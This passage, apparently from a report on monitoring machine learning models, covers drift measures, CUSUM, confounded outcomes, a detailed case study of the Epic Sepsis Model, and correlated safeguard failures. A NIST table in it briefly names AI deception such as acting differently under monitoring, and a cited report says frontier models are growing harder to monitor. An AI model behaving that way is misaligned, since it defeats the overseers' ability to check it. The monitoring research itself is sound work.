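The statistic that triggered the alert could be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the engineer needs other information, such as the dates of marketing campaigns and the data software's error logs. Leest and colleagues report that teams often keep this kind of knowledge in chat messages or personal notes, where other teams can't use it.

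### Three kinds of drift

Drift can affect a model's inputs, its predictions or the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the notation below, X stands for the inputs, Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true outcome, and P for a probability distribution.

| Type | What changes | Example | Data needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature drift | P(X) | A hospital takes over a nursing home, and its pneumonia patients are now older. | Inputs |
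| Prediction drift | P(Ŷ) | A model that used to flag 17% of patients now flags 30%. | Predictions |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | A new virus makes pneumonia deadlier for young adults. | Inputs and outcomes |

Feature drift and prediction drift are much easier to measure because neither requires waiting for outcomes. They can also reveal some serious faults quickly. If the Toronto hospital had switched to PNG files after release, anyone monitoring the share of kidneys flagged as blocked could have noticed the fault within days.

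A change in the inputs does not always make a model worse. A model that estimates risk correctly at every age will still do so when the patients get older, although staff will receive more warnings. Concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, can occur even when the inputs stay the same. It usually does make a model worse, according to Leest and colleagues, and is difficult to detect because detection requires outcomes that may arrive late or never.

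### The population stability index

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether new loan applicants resemble those in the data behind a credit model. An analyst sorts the values of a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin then and now:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of cases in a bin, usually from the training data, and a is the actual share in the live data. The sum covers all the bins. Suppose half of a hospital's pneumonia patients used to be under 65, and now 70% are:

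- The younger bin contributes (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.067.
- The older bin contributes (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.102.

The index is therefore about 0.17. Under the usual rule of thumb, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes to Lewis, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, an index from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a higher index means a substantial change.

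Suppose that before the model's release, 4% of the younger patients and 16% of the older ones died, and that the model estimates both risks correctly. The table shows two possible changes that illustrate what the index leaves out.

| | Share under 65 | Deaths, under 65 | Deaths, 65 and over | PSI for age | Are the model's estimates still right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 50% | 4% | 16% | 0 | Yes |
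| More young patients | 70% | 4% | 16% | 0.17 | Yes |
| A deadlier virus | 50% | 12% | 16% | 0 | No |

With the deadlier virus, the young patients' true risk is three times the model's estimate. The index is still zero because a equals e in both bins. Calculating the index for the model's scores would not help, since a fixed model gives the same scores to the same inputs.

Analysts usually calculate the index for one feature at a time, so they can also miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half the patients smoke and half are over 65, both in the training data and after release. If most smokers in the training data were young but most smokers after release are old, both indices stay at zero, even though the model receives many combinations that were rare in its training data.

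The fixed cut-offs also don't account for chance. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* cites work showing that the right cut-off depends on the number of cases and the number of bins. With ten equal bins and only 100 new patients a month, chance alone pushes the index above 0.1 in roughly one month in three, but this almost never happens with 1,000 patients. Chance can also hide a change. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) describes simulated data with a shift chosen to give an index of about 0.25. The index came out below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated datasets. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one dataset but not in the other.

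A significance test takes the number of cases into account, but in large datasets it can flag changes too small to matter. If the share of customers under 40 moves from 50% to 50.2% among a million customers, the change is statistically significant, but the index is only 0.00002. Few models would perform worse after so small a change. This is one reason automated tests send so many unnecessary alerts.

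### How long it takes to detect a failure

Measuring the model's errors directly avoids most of these problems, but it requires data on outcomes, and in medicine the relevant outcomes are often rare. Sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model flags, depends only on patients who turn out to have the condition. A hospital may score thousands of patients a month and have just ten such cases.

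The number of events needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁ is approximately:

n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

The value of z_α depends on how many false alarms the hospital accepts, and z_β on how sure it wants to be of detecting a real drop. For a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.645 and 0.842. Detecting a drop from 80% to 60% then requires [(1.645 × 0.40 + 0.842 × 0.49) / 0.20]², or about 29 events.

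| Fall in sensitivity | Events needed | Time with 10 events a month | Time with 2 events a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 3 months | 15 months |
| 80% to 70% | 109 | 11 months | 4½ years |
| 80% to 75% | about 420 | 3½ years | 17 years |

The hospital also has to wait for the outcomes, so if the label is death within 30 days, detecting the largest of these falls takes about four months instead of three. By then the model will have missed about 12 of the 29 patients, compared with the 6 or so it would have missed before the fall. Even after 29 events, the test has a one in five chance of not detecting the fall.

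The last column of the table could describe a small hospital, or a minority group at a larger one. Pooling all patients gives a faster answer, but only about overall performance, which can hide a decline in one group. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% in a group with a tenth of the events, overall sensitivity drops by only four points. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, also warns that fairness can get worse while overall performance looks stable.

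### Adding up small shortfalls with CUSUM

The calculation above is for a single test, but monitoring involves repeated tests. If staff run a test with a 5% false alarm rate on each month's new data, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter monthly test would reduce false alarms but would often miss a moderate fall.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that adds up small shortfalls over time. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used it to track the sensitivity of a model that reads mammograms. To detect a fall, a program updates a running total after each batch of cases:

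S_i = min(0, S_{i−1} + m_i − μ + k)

Here m_i is the sensitivity in the latest batch and μ is its normal average. The allowance k keeps small shortfalls from building up, and the minimum returns the total to zero when results are good. The program raises an alarm when the total falls below −h. Kundu and colleagues set h at four times the normal standard deviation between batches.

Suppose a hospital has ten events a month and a normal sensitivity of 80%. Chance alone then gives a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points, so h is about 51. With k set at 6 points, the running total might develop like this:

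| Month | Events flagged, out of 10 | Sensitivity | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 70% | −4 |
| 3 | 9 | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 60% | −14 |
| 5 | 6 | 60% | −28 |
| 6 | 7 | 70% | −32 |
| 7 | 5 | 50% | −56 (alarm) |

No single month looks alarming. A common rule raises an alarm when one month is more than three standard deviations below average, which here would have required a sensitivity below 42%. CUSUM detected the problem because four poor months in a row are much less likely to occur by chance than one.

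*KAISEN* explains that statisticians judge such a method by the average time to a false alarm and the delay in detecting a real change. With the settings above, a false alarm occurs less than once in ten years on average, and a lasting fall from 80% to 60% takes between four and five months to detect, plus the wait for outcomes. A smaller h would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. Running more charts also produces more false alarms, so a hospital with twenty, for different groups and measures, might have one or two a year.

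Kundu and colleagues report that CUSUM quickly detected drift in groups on which their model did poorly, but the conditions were favourable. They drew batches from existing mammograms, so they never had to wait for labels, and they changed the share of one group halfway through. They counted a mammogram as positive if a radiologist judged it suspicious or worse, and that judgement is available much sooner than a biopsy result. Some groups were too small for useful monitoring. The main dataset had 217,672 mammograms, but only 19 positive ones came from American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

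Staff can also apply CUSUM to the inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that used it to track how far new recordings differed from earlier ones in two COVID-19 audio datasets. With this approach, staff don't have to wait for outcomes, but a chart based only on inputs, like the stability index, can't detect a change that affects only the outcomes.

### When a warning changes the outcome

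Outcome data can be misleading even when they arrive on time. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate, staff may prevent the deterioration by treating the patient, and the records will then make the warning look like a false alarm. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) study this problem, which they call confounding medical interventions, in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*.

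An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A model assesses 1,000 patients and flags 100. Without extra treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others would deteriorate. Staff treat 90 of the flagged patients, which prevents two thirds of the deteriorations among those 90. The model is equally good in every row of the table.

| Patients counted | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
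|---|---|---|
| All patients, if nobody had received extra treatment | 60/100 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
| All patients, with treatment | 24/64 = 38% | 24/100 = 24% |
| Untreated patients only | 6/46 = 13% | 6/10 = 60% |

The model looks worse as the treatment becomes more effective. Counting only untreated patients makes the sensitivity even more misleading, because it excludes most of the patients the model correctly flagged, whom staff then treated. But the positive predictive value in the last row is correct, because it concerns only patients with a given prediction, and the number of them who were treated doesn't affect it.

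Feng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring how often the outcome occurs among untreated patients with a given score. This works if the decision to treat depends only on the score, or on other facts the analyst can adjust for. In practice, doctors also notice things that aren't in the records. If they treat the patients who look sickest, perhaps only three of the ten untreated patients will deteriorate, and the positive predictive value will appear to be 30%. Staff can still monitor this figure for changes as long as doctors keep selecting patients in the same way. This stops working if doctors gradually come to trust the model more and select patients differently.

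Monitoring is also harder when doctors trust the model. If they treat every patient it flags, there are no untreated flagged patients to compare them with. A hospital that follows its model closely may therefore have the least evidence about whether to rely on it. Feng and colleagues used simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has become worse.

They also tried their method, a version of CUSUM, on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm for a fixed version of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic. A version that the researchers kept retraining adapted to the changes, and its risk estimates stayed accurate.

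Retraining can also make a model worse if the outcomes are distorted. Suppose a hospital retrains a model on patients who survived because of its warnings. The new model may learn to rate such patients as low-risk and stop flagging them, for the same reason that the pneumonia models learned to treat asthma as protective. Feng and colleagues add that a hospital should use separate data for updating and monitoring a model, because using the same patients for both can bias the results.

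### Outcomes that never arrive

Some outcomes remain unknown because of the model's own decisions. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. If its model starts to reject reliable self-employed applicants by mistake, the bank will see no rise in defaults, since those applicants have no loans to default on. Naveed and colleagues list such selectively observed outcomes among the obstacles to monitoring, along with outcomes that arrive late, never arrive, or change because of a corrective action.

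A bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants could approve a small random sample of those the model would reject. It would lose some money on bad loans but could then estimate how many good customers it turns away. A hospital is less free to run this kind of test, because few doctors would send high-risk patients home to check whether a model was right about them.

When outcomes are unavailable, organisations may use substitute measures, such as how often staff override the model or an estimate of its accuracy based only on inputs and scores. Such an estimate generally has to assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, so it is least reliable when that relation does change (concept drift). In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 8 sources offered ways to handle missing outcomes, mainly substitute measures. The review lists the reliability of these measures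 as an open problem.

### What organisations monitor

Literature reviews show that monitoring work favours what is easy to measure. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies and sorted the targets of monitoring into four kinds: data, model behaviour, operations, and responsible use, which includes fairness. Model performance and drift received far more attention than responsible use and had more mature tools.

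The 94 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues most often covered feature drift, prediction drift, safety and operational measures such as speed and cost. Only two covered concept drift directly, though many others tracked predictive performance, which usually falls when concept drift occurs. Still, an organisation that tracks only the inputs and predictions of a fixed model could miss the deadlier virus in the example above.

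The reviewers also divided a machine learning system into five layers, from data preparation to business effects. None of the sources monitored all five, and only eight monitored four. A team that watches one layer may see a problem there without being able to trace it to another layer, which helps explain why so many sources report difficulty finding causes.

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broader survey of these difficulties, NIST AI 800-4. For it, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and participants from more than ten federal agencies. They focused on generative AI, which includes language models, and sorted monitoring into six categories. The table gives the main gaps and obstacles in each.

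| Category | Question | Gaps and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable labels; unclear baselines and thresholds; drift that is hard to detect |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many computers; costs beyond computing, such as human labour |
| Human factors | Are the outputs clear to people and of high quality? | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they want and how the system changes their behaviour |
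| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour, such as acting differently under monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of users who break the terms of service; complex and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; harms spread too thinly to appear in incident reports |

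Other problems affected every category. Participants described a lack of trusted standards, and one said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". Another said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. Detailed logs can also invade users' privacy, and companies have little incentive to report incidents. Asking users for feedback is a weak substitute for measurement, because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

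Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean researchers are neglecting a subject that matters to practitioners. But Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how often each problem occurs or test solutions, so their work is a better guide to what people find difficult than to which difficulties cause the most harm.

Language models need different measurements because two very different answers can both be right. Organisations often have another language model grade the answers, which is cheap but adds a second model that can make mistakes. Staff also need a log of each step taken by agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, because a good final answer can follow an invalid or unsafe action. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that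 frontier models, the most capable ones, are becoming harder to monitor.

There is little evidence on how well these monitoring methods work. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review, 78 presented a method or tool. Naveed and colleagues found no formal evaluation in 45 of these, tests on stored data or under controlled conditions in 24, and tests in live use in nine. Most of the 45 were the websites of companies or projects that offer monitoring tools. One company states that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another that its product has monitored over 10 billion predictions, but neither figure measures how many failures the product missed.

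## A sepsis model traced through every safeguard

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US patients, offers hospitals the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn staff before sepsis sets in. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of hospitals have used it. Researchers have tested it repeatedly since 2017, so we can say which safeguard found each defect and how long that took.

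### The first version and its labels

Version 1 was a logistic regression. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reports that Epic built the model with data from three health systems and that its inputs included vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Outsiders could not check these figures, because Epic shares the model's documentation only with its customers. University of Michigan researchers, quoted in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, wrote that "only limited information is publicly available" about the model's performance.

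Those researchers had access because their own hospital used the model. In 2021 they published a validation on 38,455 hospitalisations, in which the model had an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from the labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But hospitals bill differently, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. A model trained on these labels learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which may be well after it begins.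 The Michigan team used clinical criteria similar to those of US health agencies. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation, citing a hospital that measured an AUROC of 0.83 with diagnosis codes as its label.

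Epic disputed the 2021 findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and a higher one would cause fewer false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which covers every threshold. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so the alerts could have helped them. They made up 7% of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find each one.

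### Predictions that arrive after the doctor has acted

The 2021 validation left out scores from after a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but clinicians often start treatment before then. Suppose a patient arrives at 8:00 and has a score of 3. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the medical record, the score rises to 9 at 10:20, and the patient meets the criteria at 11:00. With a threshold of 6, an ordinary validation counts this as a correct warning 40 minutes ahead of sepsis, even though the doctor acted 20 minutes before the alert.

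*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the model was right before clinicians had recognised sepsis. The study used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The researchers treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis, as signs of recognition. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's performance with three different cut-off times.

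| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the last cut-off, the model did slightly worse than guessing. An external validation at another hospital would not have revealed this if it used the usual cut-off. Doctors everywhere order antibiotics and blood cultures when they suspect sepsis, so the shortcut raises the score at every site.

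Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has other causes. The model has less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Patients who never had any of the four orders also kept receiving scores until discharge, which gave them more time to reach a high one. To separate these effects, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic data and past visits, without any orders. Under the same test, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. The difference suggests that perhaps 0.06 of the fall in Epic's model came from reliance on what clinicians had done. The study covered only one medical centre.

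Kamran and colleagues compared scores and order times that were already in the hospital's records. They did not need the model's weights, so any hospital using the model could have done the same. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, had nearly made this comparison five years earlier. They tested the model on 8,206 hospitalisations in Colorado from 2017 and reported an AUROC of 0.73, again with diagnosis codes as labels. They also found that the score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. They thought this might be partly because the hospitals did not run the model in their emergency departments.

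An explanation could have revealed the problem even sooner. Version 1 was a logistic regression, so its weights were readable, and Epic said in its 2021 reply that customers had "complete transparency" into the model. A doctor who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs could have asked when that information enters the record. Kamran and colleagues cite a September 2021 news report that had already linked the model's poor results to its use of antibiotics, but no one published a measurement of the effect until 2024.

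### Alerts during the pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts. Nurses had been reporting too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared alerts at four health systems, including Michigan's, in the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and the week three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

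Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, but this cannot explain the whole change. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the share would have risen to 14% and the number of alerts would have stayed the same. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so the additional alerts may have been right or wrong. Even correct alerts could have been a burden at that time, and hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, which is treated differently from COVID-19.

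This monitoring depended on nurses complaining. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had already reached 15% in the third week, so an automatic chart of alert numbers might have prompted an investigation about a week earlier. But the chart would not have revealed the problem with treatment orders, because it does not show whether alerts came in time. To find that problem, a hospital would have had to track the delay between a clinician's first order and the alert.

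Hospitals also had little chance to learn from one another's experience. Pew points out that nobody has to report it centrally when a patient doesn't get appropriate care because of faulty AI.

### Other hospitals and the evidence in Epic's favour

Later studies showed how much version 1's results varied. In nine hospitals with more than 800,000 hospitalisations in total, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time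 was zero minutes.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 of the sepsis model, covering 11 sites. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and every site was below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Two of the studies used patients from the same Michigan hospital in overlapping years, so they are not independent. For Epic's model that predicts death or a transfer to intensive care, the pooled AUROC was 0.79, close to Epic's figure of 0.80. For the sepsis model, the meta-analysis used Kamran and colleagues' figure of 0.62, not 0.47. Adding more validations with the usual cut-off made the estimate more reliable, but it could not show the effect of treatment orders.

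The best evidence for version 1 comes from a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Patients whose care team received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. This is consistent with the AUROC of 0.47, because an alert that follows a blood culture order may still speed up the antibiotics even though it adds no new information about the diagnosis. The benefit may depend on how a hospital organises its response, since Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

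### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. Citing company documents, STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. The new model combines many small decision trees. It may predict better than a logistic regression, but it is harder for a reviewer to interpret because it has no single weight for each feature.

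*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) in four health systems, each of which had retrained the model on its own records. Version 2 sent the live alerts while version 1 ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. For each health system, they chose a threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

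| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
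| Sensitivity if the excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version was clearly better than version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% on these patients. This time Epic's own AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 was in line with the outside results. The second row of the table shows only a small drop when the researchers ignored scores from after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so the worst defect of version 1 seems largely repaired.

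Dutta and colleagues repeated this check at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system that ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters before deciding whether to use it. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, excluding scores produced after clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC of 0.89. Excluding scores produced after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. That exclusion raised another measure of performance, so the drop may partly reflect a different mix of patients, but it is a reason to keep checking.

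Hospitals need to validate the model themselves because the threshold that catches a given share of sepsis cases can differ between them. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, and a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its patients with sepsis.

### Patients whom the validation left out

The last two rows of the table concern a gap in the validation. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour for patients who do not yet have the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, so Epic recommends ignoring those scores. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour without a blood count.

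At Michigan this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining 69.9%, so the model warned staff about 0.60 × 0.699, or 42%, of all the cases. Staff may recognise many of the excluded patients without help, since these patients are already very ill on arrival. But a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases will find that it catches fewer. This calculation is possible because the study reports the exclusions.

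The labels are also incomplete, because a patient counts as a sepsis case only after having a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. The results therefore omit patients with sepsis whom nobody treated, although a warning could help them most. Live alerts may also have prompted some of the orders that define a case, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers think this effect was small because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 was introduced.

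The same gap limits the fairness audit. The researchers compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that it closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. That is reassuring about the recorded cases, but if clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the audit counts those patients as healthy and cannot detect the difference. Predictions can also be worse for some groups even when performance follows this trend. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without local retraining at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.75 for patients over 69 and 0.86 for those aged 34 to 69, with false alarm rates of 32% and 9% respectively.

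### The burden of alerts

Most validations of the sepsis model use one score per hospital stay, usually the highest before sepsis begins, but nurses and doctors receive repeated alerts during a stay. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, staff would have had to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The researchers recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours, but note that this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

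Tuttle and colleagues found a larger problem with silencing. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest score from each stay. When they judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. When each alert also silenced later ones for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence the model just before the patient developed sepsis. A hospital might get better figures after retraining the model on its own patients. In the four health systems that had done so, the AUROC for individual scores was 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour period, but the study of those systems did not calculate an AUROC with silencing.

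A better model also helps only the hospitals that install it. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. This was almost three years after the release of version 2 and 18 months after Kamran and colleagues published their results.

The table lists the main defects. Delays run from 2017 for version 1, when the Colorado hospitals were already using it, and from November 2022 for version 2, when it was released. The last column is a judgement based on the information that existed at the time.

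| Defect | Safeguard that found it | Delay | Safeguard that could have found it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: labels based on billing codes and clinicians' actions | External validation with clinical criteria, 2021 | About 4 years | Data audit of the label's definition, before training |
| Version 1: reliance on treatment orders | Validation limited to scores before treatment, 2024 | More than 6 years, with a warning sign in 2019 | Explanation: a doctor reading the list of inputs and their weights |
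| Version 1: large differences between hospitals | External validation at nine hospitals, 2023 | About 6 years | Validation: a silent run at each hospital before use |
| Version 1: surge in alerts during the pandemic | Monitoring, through nurses' complaints | 3 to 4 weeks at Michigan | Monitoring: an automatic chart of the share of patients with alerts |
| Version 2: no reliable early score for up to 30% of sepsis cases | Epic's own validation found the unstable scores; external validation counted the patients, 2026 | More than 3 years for the count | Validation: a count of excluded patients in each hospital's silent run |
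| Version 2: silencing that can hide useful alerts | Validation of individual scores, 2026 | About 3½ years | Validation: a silent run that simulates the silencing rule |

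## How safeguards fail together

Combining safeguards adds less protection the more often they miss the same defects. Local validation with the usual cut-off, external validation and a chart of alert numbers would all have missed the sepsis model's reliance on treatment orders, so a hospital that ran all three would have been no better protected against this defect than if it had run only one.

### Swiss cheese and the product rule

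The usual picture of combined safeguards comes from James Reason (2000), a psychologist who wrote about medical accidents. Each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and the holes are its weaknesses. A hazard reaches the patient only if it passes through a hole in every slice. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of the metaphor, describes the holes as opening and closing at random, so they line up only by chance.

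If safeguards are independent, whether one misses a defect has no bearing on whether another does. The share of defects that all of them miss is then the product of their separate miss rates. If a data audit and a validation test each miss 20% of a model's defects, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and a third safeguard with the same miss rate brings this down to 0.8%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example, in which ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion times. By this rule, an organisation can get excellent protection by combining enough mediocre checks, although each one also adds false alarms.

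In practice the holes line up more often than that. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page on a US government patient safety site, gives an example from surgery. An X-ray technologist in a hurry mislabels a film, a surgeon in a hurry does not notice, and the staff rush through marking where to operate. The hurry weakens all three protections. In a shared failure like this, which engineers call common-cause failure, one cause makes several safeguards miss the same defect.

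### Adding correlation

For two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula adds a term for correlation to the product. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply it to pairs of AI models that check the same claims:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if the safeguards are independent. If each safeguard misses 20% of defects, the pair's miss rate is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 12% of defects, three times the 4% given by the product rule. At a correlation of 1, it misses 20%, so the second safeguard adds nothing.

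The joint miss rate can never be higher than that of the better safeguard, but it can be much lower. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5%. They err together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent and up to 5% of the time if they are not. Someone who knows only the individual error rates could therefore misjudge the joint rate by a factor of ten.

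### Some defects are hard for everyone

Safeguards' failures can be correlated even if the people who build them never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder than others, and programs tend to fail together on the hard ones. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, made a similar argument for hardware. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, with defects in place of inputs.

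Let θ(x) be the difficulty of defect x, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen safeguard misses it. The proof for two safeguards takes three steps:

1. For any one defect x, two independently built safeguards both miss it with a chance of θ(x)².
2. The joint miss rate is the average of this over all defects, E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is, by definition, E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

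The product rule gives the squared mean, and the variance is never negative, so the pair performs at least as badly as the rule predicts. It matches the prediction only if every defect is equally hard to find.

Suppose 80% of defects are easy and 20% are hard, and each safeguard misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. The average miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80, or 20%, as before. The variance of the miss rate across defects is 0.09, so two safeguards both miss 0.20² + 0.09, or 13%, of defects.

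| Safeguards | Easy defects all miss | Hard defects all miss | All defects | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 64% | 13% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 51% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 5 | almost none | 33% | 6.6% | 0.03% |
| 10 | almost none | 11% | 2.1% | 0.00001% |

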